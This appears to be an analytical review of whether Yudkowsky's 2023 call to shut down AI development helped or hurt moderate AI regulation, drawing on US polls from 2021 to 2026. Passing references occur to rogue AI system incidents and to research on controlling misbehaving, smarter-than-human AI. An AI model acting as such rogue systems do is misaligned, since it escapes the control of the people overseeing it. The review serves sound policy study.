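# Evidence on Whether Maximalist AI Risk Messaging Helped or Hurt Moderate Policy Goals

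## The question, the 2023 op-ed and what would count as evidence

People who want governments to act on the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how to talk about them. Some use maximalist messages, stating publicly that AI will probably kill everyone or demanding that its development stop outright. Others campaign for moderate measures, which let development continue under conditions such as reporting, safety testing, audits, licensing or liability for harm. The two camps share many members and beliefs, and since 2023 they have argued about whether maximalist messages make moderate measures easier or harder to pass.

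The dispute is about what scholars of social movements call a radical flank effect, a change in support for a movement's moderates that its radicals cause. The effect is positive if support rises and negative if it falls. In AI, the argument centred on "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky that TIME published on 29 March 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit that had by then spent about two decades on the problem of controlling machines smarter than people.

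### Three documents from the spring of 2023

Yudkowsky was answering the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. Its signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories would not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The laboratories were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The signatories said they did not want a pause on AI development in general. They also called for moderate measures: new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, the AI researchers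 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director.

Yudkowsky did not sign. He argued in the op-ed that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful AI under anything like present conditions, everyone will die. Researchers needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making a superhuman system safe could easily take half that long. He also argued that researchers could not learn from failure in the usual way, because the first serious failure would kill them. He therefore considered six months far too short.

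He instead wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the large clusters of graphics processors (GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also thought they should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the nuclear powers among them should accept some risk of one.

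That passage drew much of the attention. Vice ran a headline saying, in effect, that Yudkowsky preferred nuclear war to advanced AI. He replied on Twitter that he had proposed destroying a dangerous datacentre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, but had never proposed nuclear strikes. He also granted that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to enforce a treaty on countries that had not signed it, and said he did not expect governments to adopt the plan. The headline complicates any study of the op-ed's influence, because people who knew the op-ed only through coverage like this were reacting to a harsher message than the one he wrote.

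The third document came two months later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on 30 May. The 22-word statement, which names no policy, begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the Center, a San Francisco non-profit, explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it hoped to open up discussion. In the press release, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned policy only in general terms, referring to guardrails, institutions and international cooperation.

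The documents show that an extreme claim about risk does not always come with an extreme policy demand. The May statement concerns extinction, but it demands no particular policy and its signatories gave no probability of extinction. The March letter calls for a halt, but only a short one for the largest models, and its signatories wanted research to go on. It presents the loss of human control as a question, next to questions about propaganda and jobs. Only the op-ed combines the claim that everyone will die with the demand to shut everything down, so it alone is a maximalist message in the full sense.

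People who worry about existential risk can still disagree about policy. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which works on safeguards against misbehaving AI, divides the camps by strategy. His "radicals", such as the staff of MIRI and the campaigners of PauseAI, advocate burdensome restrictions on how companies develop AI. His "moderates" look for modest precautions that companies might actually take. Shlegeris counts himself among the moderates, though he too worries about existential risk. So the public's reaction to the word "extinction" is little evidence of how it would react to a worldwide ban, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating the two as the same.

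### Four ways to help or hurt a moderate measure

Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that would make AI companies test their largest models and report the results. The op-ed could change the rule's chances of passing in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

One is contrast, in which a reporting rule looks mild next to a global shutdown backed by airstrikes. If contrast is at work, people who have heard both proposals should find the reporting rule less extreme, and support it more, than people who have heard only about the rule. They need not like the shutdown, and rejecting it may even help, but they need to have both proposals in mind and see them as separate. Over years, the same process could move the Overton window, the range of policies that a person can propose in public without listeners dismissing them as unthinkable.

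A message can also change an issue's salience, meaning how important people rank it against other issues, without changing which side they take. A frightening op-ed might leave support for the reporting rule unchanged and still move AI from the bottom of voters' lists of concerns towards the middle. Added attention strengthens whichever side already has the majority, so it helps the rule only if most voters already favour it. Researchers could detect this effect by asking people to rank their concerns, but not by asking only whether they favour or oppose the rule.

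Association works against the moderates. A senator who finds the op-ed absurd may conclude that everyone who talks about AI risk belongs to the same crowd, and stop returning calls from the people behind the reporting rule. If so, support for the rule or trust in its advocates should fall, and fall furthest among those who most dislike the maximalist message. Moderates who share institutions, funders or vocabulary with the maximalists would be the most exposed. Such overlap was common in 2023, as Soares's signature on the March letter shows. The May statement complicates matters, because the chief executives of the leading laboratories signed it too. After that, the demand for a shutdown marked someone as a radical much more than the claim about extinction risk did.

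The last route is through opponents. Companies and investors who would have put up with a reporting rule might come to see it as the first step towards a shutdown, and hire lobbyists or fund candidates to stop it. This could happen without any change in public opinion. The evidence would be in spending, testimony, votes and vetoes. A related danger is that one political party adopts the cause and the other rejects it for that reason.

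Several of these effects can occur at once and in opposite directions. If a poll finds no change in support, people may not have noticed the op-ed, or it may have won over as many people through contrast as it put off through association. The effects can also differ by audience, so voters may become more supportive of a rule while the legislators who must pass it become more wary.

### What the advocates claim

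Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, has made the fullest case that radicals make room for moderates. She argued in 2023 that campaigning for an indefinite global pause pushes the Overton window towards caution, which makes the work of insiders seem "more moderate and less controversial". She also argued that demanding a pause shifts the burden of proof, so that companies would have to show their systems are safe rather than critics having to show they are dangerous. Public pressure, in her account, would also help politicians who wanted licensing or monitoring to resist the industry's lobbyists.

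Her main evidence was her earlier work in animal advocacy. She observed that meat and egg producers make welfare pledges to groups such as the Humane League while a more radical group, Direct Action Everywhere, may break into a farm at night and film what it finds. This kind of contrast depends on more than perceptions, because a company settles with the moderates to avoid a worse alternative. The analogy is weak in one respect, since an activist's film can hurt a producer's reputation, whereas an op-ed demanding a shutdown that no government is considering gives an AI company little to fear.

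Elmore had heard many times since April 2023 that rash campaigners would discredit everyone else. She allowed that this fear may have been reasonable while the community was small and the idea of AI risk obscure, but thought the danger shrank as more people formed their own opinions. She took the risk of partisanship most seriously. If Donald Trump said he wanted to pause AI, she wrote, his opponents would drift towards the other side and the phrase "pause AI" would become useless. In *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026), she recalled safety experts in Berkeley telling her three years earlier that a pause polled well but that voters did not care about it. She countered that Americans now rank AI danger above abortion and guns, and that Mitt Romney, the former Republican senator and presidential candidate, has called the risk of extinction an urgent national priority. This is decent evidence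 that the Overton window moved, but it doesn't show who or what moved it.

Others disagree with her and argue that pausing is bad politics. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, compared pause advocates with people who oppose new housing near their homes. Those people usually ask for houses that are affordable, suit the neighbourhood and leave the birds alone, which is harder to object to than opposing houses outright. Clare thought pause advocates could similarly ask that a company prove a very large and surprising model safe before releasing it, without using the word "pause". Anton Leicht was harsher after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt datacentre construction. *Press Play To Continue* calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics".

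Clare's critics had two good replies. The first was that if nobody knows how to prove such a model safe, a rule demanding proof is in effect a pause. The second was that movements against nuclear power and genetically modified crops opposed the technology by name and still won a great deal. Clare's claim and Elmore's can also both be true. Clare was asking which demand has the best chance of becoming law. Elmore's argument about moderates holds if demanding a pause improves the chances of some other policy, even if a pause itself never becomes law. Critics of Clare gave the example of Extinction Rebellion, the British climate group, saying that its demand for net-zero emissions by 2025 had brought the 2050 target into the mainstream.

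In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urged people, especially those who work in AI policy, to say what they actually believe, "loudly and often". He argued that listeners pick up on social cues. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill us all, they learn to find the belief shameful, but they are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat. In the discussion that followed, he added that people waste the meeting and can seem insincere when they lead with a milder worry, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, because they think it more palatable. He based these claims largely on his own conversations with officials.

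Soares expects the plain message to persuade the person who hears it, so his argument doesn't depend on moderates looking reasonable by comparison. Researchers can test this claim by showing different people different messages. He is defending candour about risk more than any particular policy, and a moderate could take his advice in full by telling a senator that AI may well kill everyone and then asking for a reporting rule.

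### The missing comparison

Measuring the op-ed's effect would require comparing the months after March 2023 with the same months in a world where TIME never published it, but nobody can observe that world. Comparing support before and after the op-ed can get even the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose 50% of people favoured licensing in February and 60% in June, but 62% would have favoured it in June without the op-ed. Then the op-ed lowered support by two points, even though support rose by ten points over the period.

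What stands in the way is a set of confounders, which are other events or differences that could explain a change credited to the message. The spring of 2023 was unusually full of them:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, which gives millions of people their first conversation with a capable AI.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: the date on the pause letter, which most of the press covers a week later.
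- Early May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, announces that he has left Google and warns of the technology's dangers.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement. Hinton's name tops the list, as AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023) noted.

Of these, the pause letter makes it hardest to isolate the op-ed's effect. Fortune (2023) reported the letter, with its first 1,100 or so signatories, on 29 March, the same day the op-ed appeared. The Future of Life Institute (2023) explained two days later that someone had shared the letter on social media before its embargo ended, so it had no clear public release date either. Pollsters had no time to run a survey between the two, and many readers will have come across the op-ed as a comment on the letter. If support for a pause was high in April, the cause may have been the letter,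 the op-ed, or both together, with the op-ed making a six-month pause sound modest.

The causes of later changes are no easier to identify. In the discussion of Soares's essay, a critic attributed a shift in Washington's Overton window almost entirely to AI becoming more capable. Soares replied that this effect was real but smaller than the critic implied. He guessed that people who had taken the arguments to members of Congress, especially those who spoke bluntly, were a big part of the cause. A gradual shift from year to year fits both explanations, because AI capabilities and advocacy grew over the same period.

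Any effect on public opinion may also have been too small for polls to detect. Suppose one adult in twenty heard of the op-ed, and that hearing of it moved their support for licensing by ten percentage points, a large effect for a magazine article. National support would shift by half a point. A poll of a thousand people has a margin of error of about three points, so it could not reliably detect that shift even if nothing else had happened that spring. This counts against confident claims on either side, because flat polls would be consistent with the op-ed having done either harm or good. MIRI conceded in its 2024 communications strategy that the effectiveness of op-eds and interviews is hard to measure.

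Where there is no natural comparison, researchers can create one with a randomised experiment. They assign people by chance to see a message or not, so that ChatGPT, Hinton and everything else affect both groups equally, and any difference beyond chance comes from the message. The setting is artificial, because participants read the warning at someone's request and answer questions minutes later, with no senator's office or newspaper headline in between. An experiment can test contrast quite well, and association too, at least among ordinary members of the public, but it cannot show whether a company hired lobbyists because of what Yudkowsky wrote. That requires studying particular bills and the people who fought over them, though each bill is a single case and the participants have reasons to remember it their own way.

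## Polls taken in the weeks after the op-ed

Pollsters began asking Americans about a pause within a week of the op-ed. On 3 April 2023, the online polling company YouGov (2023) told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause on certain large AI systems, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure. YouGov next asked how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were concerned (19% very and 27% somewhat), while 40% were not.

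These are high figures for a proposal that had been in the news for five days. But respondents heard only the signatories' side, and just before the pause question they had answered one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence. People complained about this on social media and in the press, so YouGov ran a second poll to test the complaints.

### YouGov's second poll

The second poll surveyed 1,000 adult citizens from 7 to 11 April. YouGov dropped the question about machine intelligence and moved the pause question after the ones about extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity in general, then listed AI alongside eight other possible causes and let people say that a given cause was impossible. Concern about AI hardly changed, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned.

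AI came fifth of the nine causes at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. Earlier in the same poll, only 43% were concerned about human extinction from any cause, less than for AI alone. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more likely than the general case that includes it. Many people will evidently express concern about a danger once a pollster names it, whether or not they had thought about it before.

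YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the pause question. When the question gave no arguments, 57% were in favour of a six-month pause and 22% were against. With the original wording, which mentioned the letter and the fears raised in it, 61% were in favour and 19% against. A third version added that critics thought the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with large benefits, and 60% were in favour and 20% against. YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

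That somewhat overstates what a test of this size can show. If the company divided its sample evenly, about 333 people saw each version. With support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 7.5 percentage points. The four-point gap between the plain and original wordings could easily be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a true effect of ten points, or with a small one in the other direction. The test is the first randomised experiment on a message in this account, but it used the letter's message and measured support for the letter's own demand. It therefore provides no evidence on whether a call for a shutdown makes licensing look reasonable.

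The drop between the two polls is harder to dismiss. On identical wording, support fell from 69% to 61% and opposition rose from 13% to 19%. The first sample was so large that nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 333 people in the second. The margin of error on the difference in support is about five points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain an eight-point drop. But the sample had changed from adults to citizens, and the question order had changed too. The new order might have been expected to raise support, because people had just been thinking about AI ending the human race. Perhaps AI seemed less threatening next to nuclear war, or perhaps the first poll's question about superhuman intelligence had alarmed people more. The same pollster, using the same words, got results eight points apart in about a week, which is a bigger swing than a magazine op-ed is likely to have caused.

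Support for a pause then settled. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list the group updated until January 2024, includes YouGov polls that found 56% in favor of a six-month pause and 20% against in early June, and 58% in favor and 19% against in late August. The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement came out between the April and June polls and had no visible effect on them.

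### Support without much worry

Rethink Priorities, a think tank that polls regularly on AI, ran a survey on 14 April. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, recruited 2,523 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 2,444 who passed their attention checks. Because Prolific's users are not representative of the country, the researchers modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, education, party and other characteristics, then used census data to estimate how the whole adult population would have answered.

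They estimated that 51% would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose it, with 20% neutral. They had tried to make their question more even-handed than YouGov's by saying that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed, and they thought this might explain the lower support. Some weak supporters must also have chosen the neutral option. That probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because among people who took a side, 67% were in favour in their poll, compared with 75% on YouGov's balanced wording.

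Regulation was more popular than a pause. When Elsey and Moss asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines, 70% said yes and 21% said no. An agency with the FDA's powers would be a strict form of moderate policy, since companies would need its approval before selling anything.

Of the same respondents, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's negative effects in their daily lives. Only 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, although 22% thought so for fifty years. When Elsey and Moss asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 42% picked nuclear war and 4% picked AI. A report could therefore cite competent polls from the same few days in April to show either that nearly half of Americans were concerned about extinction by AI or that one in 25 thought AI the most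 likely cause of human extinction.

Elsey and Moss inferred that Americans would be receptive to well-designed regulation, but that there might be "little mass appeal" in positions much more extreme than the public's own. They added that messages promoting such positions could still shift opinion. In their data, people who thought extinction more likely were also more inclined to support a pause. The equivalent link with support for FDA-style regulation was weaker, and the researchers did not consider it robust. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that persuading more people of the extinction risk might increase support for a pause more than support for the moderate measure, regulation, which already appealed to many people who did not expect extinction.

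Salience was also low. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reported that fewer than 1% of Americans considered AI the country's most important issue. If the spring warnings had raised AI's salience, daily worry should have risen too. Rethink Priorities repeated its worry question on 2 and 3 June, after Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement. The share who never worried had fallen from 27% to 24%, and the share who worried a fair amount had risen from 21% to 24%. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52% chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen respondent from the earlier survey, where 50% would mean no change. The researchers could not rule out that worry had stayed the same.

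### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

The June poll was mainly about the extinction statement. An estimated 59% agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Rethink Priorities warned that agreeing with the statement might not mean supporting particular policies, and that people might support some of those policies while rejecting the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war.

The people who disagreed matter most for the association argument. For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, researchers showed the statement to a new sample of 1,101 people and asked them to explain their answers. They then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed, counting a comment under more than one heading where it made more than one point:

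- Other problems matter more: 36%
- AI will not cause extinction: 23.4%
- AI is not a threat yet: 21.6%
- Humans will stay in control of AI: 8.8%
- AI has benefits: 8.8%
- AI is not capable of such harm: 5%
- The fear comes from science fiction: 2.9%

The most common objection was that other problems came first. The statement partly prompted this by inviting a comparison with nuclear war, which many respondents made. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others named climate change. The younger half of the sample was much more likely than the older half to raise the objection (43% against 28%).

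Very few of these 342 respondents were scornful. About ten dismissed the risk as science fiction, although some of those who flatly denied it may have felt the same way. Several who rejected the extinction claim also said that AI should be monitored or used carefully. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that the claim discredits moderate policies by association, at least among the general public. However, the sample was small and unweighted, and Rethink Priorities pointed out that people do not always know why they hold an opinion. The researchers also did not ask these respondents about licensing or testing. Asking half of them before showing the statement and half afterwards would have directly tested whether it put its critics off moderate measures.

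### Two widely reported polls

In mid-May, a Reuters/Ipsos poll asked 4,415 adults whether AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful as to put humankind's future at risk. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reports that 61% agreed, and The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* adds that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The 61% became one of the year's most quoted numbers, but respondents could agree just by thinking such harm was possible, so it is best read alongside Elsey and Moss's 9% and 22%.

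About 70% of people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 saw AI as a threat to humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's voters. Some campaigners feared that AI risk would become a concern of only one party, but that had not happened by May. If anything, concern was higher among Republican voters, whose party is usually less keen on regulation.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an advocacy group as well as a pollster, published its first poll that summer. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for it between 18 and 21 July. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI says its core mission is to "demonstrate that the general public has valid concerns about the future ...", and that it will press lawmakers to act. The announcement also contains an error in AIPI's favour. It contrasts the 72% of voters who wanted to slow AI down with 8% who wanted to speed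 it up, but AI Impacts lists 12% for that question and 8% for a different one.

The policy results are still useful because AIPI asked the same voters about moderate measures and a compulsory pause. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*, 64% supported a package of licences, safety evaluations and independent audits for advanced models, and 13% opposed it. Requiring companies to show a model is safe before releasing it had similar support, at 65% to 11%. The AI Impacts list gives 49% in favour of a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% against. Some of the gap may come from the brief arguments that respondents read before the licensing question and apparently not before the pause question. Still, voters distinguished between the two proposals, as a contrast effect would require. The poll can't show whether the pause made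 licensing look better, because AIPI had no second group that heard only about licensing.

### Was regulation popular before the op-ed?

The popularity of moderate measures in April and July would be better evidence for Elmore's side if they had been unpopular in March. They weren't. The AI Impacts list includes several other polls on regulation, by Monmouth University, the polling firms Public First and Ipsos, and the progressive group Data for Progress. Set beside the polls above, they show majority or near-majority support on both sides of 29 March, the date of the op-ed:

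| Date in 2023 | Pollster | Measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Monmouth | Federal agency like the FDA | 55% | 41% |
| 19 March | Public First | New agency like the FDA | 50% | 23% |
| 24 March | Data for Progress | Dedicated federal AI agency | 62% | 27% |
| 14 April | Elsey and Moss | Federal agency like the FDA | 70% | 21% |
| 26 April | Ipsos | Licences or certificates for developers | 74% | 12% |
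| 26 April | Ipsos | Oversight body for AI | 69% | 18% |
| 18–21 July | AIPI | Licences, evaluations and audits | 64% | 13% |
| 9 September | Data for Progress | Dedicated federal AI agency | 62% | 27% |

Support for regulating AI was 15 points higher in Elsey and Moss's mid-April poll than in Monmouth's January poll, but this is far more likely to reflect differences between the polls than a change in opinion. Elsey and Moss modelled their question closely on Monmouth's. They also borrowed Monmouth's question about whether AI would do more good or more harm, and the share expecting more good was 9% in January and 48% in April. If both changes were real, Americans became much more optimistic about AI and more eager to regulate it in the same ten weeks, while newspapers filled up with warnings. Monmouth telephoned 805 people and described AI to them as "computers that can think for themselves",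 which sounds more sinister than the chatbot they may have had in mind.

Data for Progress provides better evidence because it asked likely voters the same question twice, five days before the op-ed and more than five months after it. Both times, 62% supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 27% opposed it. Each poll had about 1,190 respondents, so the margin of error on the change is roughly four points. The op-ed, the letter, Hinton's warnings, the extinction statement and everything else that happened between March and September therefore had no large combined effect, in either direction, on support for this moderate measure. They could still have shifted support by a point or two, or one of them could have had a larger effect that something else cancelled out.

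Opinion on AI regulation in general has also been stable since then. In late August 2023, 52% of Americans told YouGov that AI should be much more regulated, and 26% said somewhat more. YouGov (2026) found 48% and 27% this spring.

The op-ed's own demand had much less support. When Public First asked about banning new AI research ten days before the op-ed appeared, 24% called it a good idea and 48% called it a bad one. Such a ban goes further than Yudkowsky's moratorium on large training runs, but the result suggests that the public already favoured something much milder than he proposed.

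None of these pollsters asked respondents whether they had seen the op-ed, and none named Yudkowsky. Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023) came closest. Between 3 and 6 April, the company told 2,203 adults that Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had called for a pause. It also asked how much they had heard about artificial general intelligence, a machine able to do any task a human can, and 59% said "a lot" or "some". In the same poll, 67% had not used any AI applications in the past month. A question about the op-ed would have shown how many respondents had seen it and whether their views on regulation differed from everyone else's. Even then, its readers may already have held different views before they read it.

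## Surveys that asked the same question before and after 2023

Repeating a question in the same words largely avoids the problem that spoiled the comparison between Monmouth's January poll and Elsey and Moss's April poll. Only a few organisations asked Americans about AI both before and after March 2023, and most of their questions were about worry or awareness.

The best-known series is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which lists every result since 2021 for a question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports how many Americans mentioned AI, robots or computers when asked to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. *Artificial Intelligence, Morality,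 and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) began a Sentience Institute series on whether people would support bans on AI that has feelings and on two ways of merging humans with machines.

Two other series cover topics closer to moderate policy. YouGov (2024) repeated a question about whether various industries should face more regulation. MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023) compares two polls that Harris ran for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. One question was whether industry should invest more in AI assurance, meaning checks that a system does what it should without unacceptable risk.

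| Pollster | Answer | Before the op-ed | After the op-ed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% (Nov 2021), 38% (Dec 2022) | 52% (Aug 2023), 51% (Aug 2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Names AI as a possible cause of extinction | 7% (Dec 2022) | 12% (Apr 2023), 15% (Apr 2024), 24% (Dec 2025), 34% (Aug 2026) |
| Sentience Institute | Would ban sentient AI | 58% (late 2021) | 70% (2023) |
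| Sentience Institute | Would ban AI-enhanced humans | 63% (late 2021) | 71% (2023) |
| Sentience Institute | Would ban robot-human hybrids | 65% (late 2021) | 72% (2023) |
| MITRE | Industry should invest more in AI assurance | 70% (Nov 2022) | 81% (July 2023) |
| YouGov | AI should be more regulated | 58% (Feb 2023) | 72% (Sept 2024) |

Almost every number rose between the earlier and later surveys. None of the pollsters can say how much of the rise would have happened without the op-ed, but the timing and size of the changes rule out some explanations.

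### One jump in general concern

Pew's 2021 question described AI at greater length than the later ones, so the best comparison starts in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Between then and the first week of August 2023, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. Sampling error is far too small to explain this (Pew's latest poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points). Most of the newly concerned seem to have previously felt equally concerned and excited, since the share who felt that way fell from 46% to 36%.

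*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks Pew's series down by age. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30, by 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in both older groups. Whatever caused the jump therefore reached people of all ages about equally. ChatGPT and several months of news coverage fit that pattern better than an op-ed in one magazine, though the op-ed was part of the coverage.

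The overall figure has hardly moved since. This counts against crediting the change to advocates, because they campaigned far more in the three years after August 2023 than in the eight months before it. It counts equally against the view that people become more concerned as AI becomes more capable. Concern did change within some age groups. From 2023 to 2026, it rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park also report that 71% of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Many people who tell Pew they are concerned may be thinking about work rather than extinction.

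Other pollsters found less stable opinions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup's figures start in 2023, so they cannot show whether opinion had already worsened that year, but they show that public concern can fall while the warnings continue.

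Worry about human extinction from AI was already growing before the op-ed. Monmouth University (2023) asked Americans in 2015 and again in January 2023 how worried they were that intelligent machines could threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who were very worried from 16% to 25%. Over the same period, views on whether AI would do more good or more harm barely changed. People who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried about extinction as people who had heard little or nothing, which would be surprising if news coverage had been frightening them. Monmouth does not seem to have published a third poll on the question.

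The Centre for the Governance of AI (2023), a British research group, surveyed 4,000 Americans in January and February 2023 and found 8% more agreement than in 2018 that AI needs careful management. Together with Monmouth's figures, this means that any rise through 2023 would partly continue an earlier trend, at least for some questions. Pew's series does not fit that pattern, since concern rose only one point in the year before ChatGPT had time to spread.

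In Britain, the research institute NatCen asked about six uses of AI in 2022/23 and again in 2024/25, and found more concern about five. Concern rose most, from 44% to 59%, about systems that assess eligibility for welfare. Yudkowsky didn't write about welfare claims, so people were evidently becoming more wary of AI for reasons unrelated to his argument.

### Extinction, with and without a prompt

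The Existential Risk Observatory's question is closer to the op-ed's subject. Because respondents have to think of AI themselves, their answers avoid the problem YouGov ran into, where a quarter of people will express concern about an alien invasion if a pollster mentions one. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, the month after the op-ed. The Observatory recruited about 300 people through Prolific. For two samples of that size, the 95% confidence interval for the change is

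5 ± 1.96 × √(7 × 93/300 + 12 × 88/300) ≈ 5 ± 4.7 points.

So the true rise could have been between almost nothing and nearly ten points. The Observatory gives 300 as its general sample size but does not list the size of each wave. If the first wave had only 150 people, the interval would include zero. Even a real rise of five points could not be attributed to the op-ed alone, because it would also have followed ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the pause letter.

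The change from 12% to 15% over the following year could easily be noise, but the next two increases, to 24% and then 34%, are both larger than their margins of error. Most of the growth therefore came at least a year after the op-ed. The largest rise came in the eight months to August 2026, though the monthly pace was about the same as between December 2022 and April 2023. The Observatory suggests that more capable AI and a summer of incidents with rogue AI systems may explain that last rise. It also says that some participants did not take the questions seriously, and that the 34% isn't very meaningful on its own but the direction can be trusted.

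YouGov asks respondents how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. The series began after the op-ed, so it has no baseline. In early April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% by November (YouGov, *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and 36% in a poll that ended on 3 December 2024 (Nanji, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*). It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and YouGov found 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026.

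Americans were therefore about as concerned about extinction this spring as they had been three years earlier, after a dip of roughly ten points. Between March and June 2025, as that concern recovered, the share who were very concerned also rose by five points for deepfakes, dependence on technology, the loss of human creativity, and the decline in face-to-face contact. Concern about extinction seems to rise and fall with people's general mood about AI.

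The two series suggest that the warnings may have made the idea much more familiar without alarming a larger share of the public. The share of people who say they are concerned when YouGov raises the subject is the same as in 2023, but nearly three times as many now bring up AI themselves. This is consistent with Elmore's claim that the Overton window has moved, because listeners are less likely to dismiss an idea they have already had themselves. But being familiar with the risk isn't the same as supporting a policy. Otto, who reported the Observatory's 24% reading in December 2025, wrote that people who were aware of the risk often supported a government-mandated pause, though he still thought a majority for regulation aimed specifically at extinction was unlikely.

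### Bans that were popular before anyone campaigned for them

The Sentience Institute's series is the only one in the table about bans. Pauketat and colleagues surveyed 1,232 Americans in November and December 2021 and found that majorities already supported bans on sentient AI, AI-enhanced humans and robot-human hybrids. By 2023, support had risen by about 12 points for the ban on sentient AI, about 8 points for the ban on AI-enhanced humans and about 7 points for the ban on robot-human hybrids. With samples of a thousand or more, chance is unlikely to explain changes of that size.

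The rise in support for bans is hard to credit to Yudkowsky's op-ed. He did demand a ban, but he was worried about AI that is smarter than people, whether or not it has feelings, and he did not ask for a ban on cyborgs. It may matter more that most people already endorsed a ban when a survey offered them one in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone outside a small community had heard an argument for banning AI.

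Part of the reason may be that people tend to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them. In 2023, 71% of the Institute's respondents supported government regulation that slows AI down. When the Institute asked about opposition instead, 37% opposed such regulation, although consistent answers would have left no more than 29%. That year 64% also backed a global ban on datacentres large enough to train AI smarter than people, which is close to what Yudkowsky wanted. Shortly before the op-ed, Public First had found 24% in favour of banning new AI research. A rise of 40 points in a few months is not believable, and the questions differed too much for the comparison to show whether the op-ed affected opinion.

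### Did support for regulation rise?

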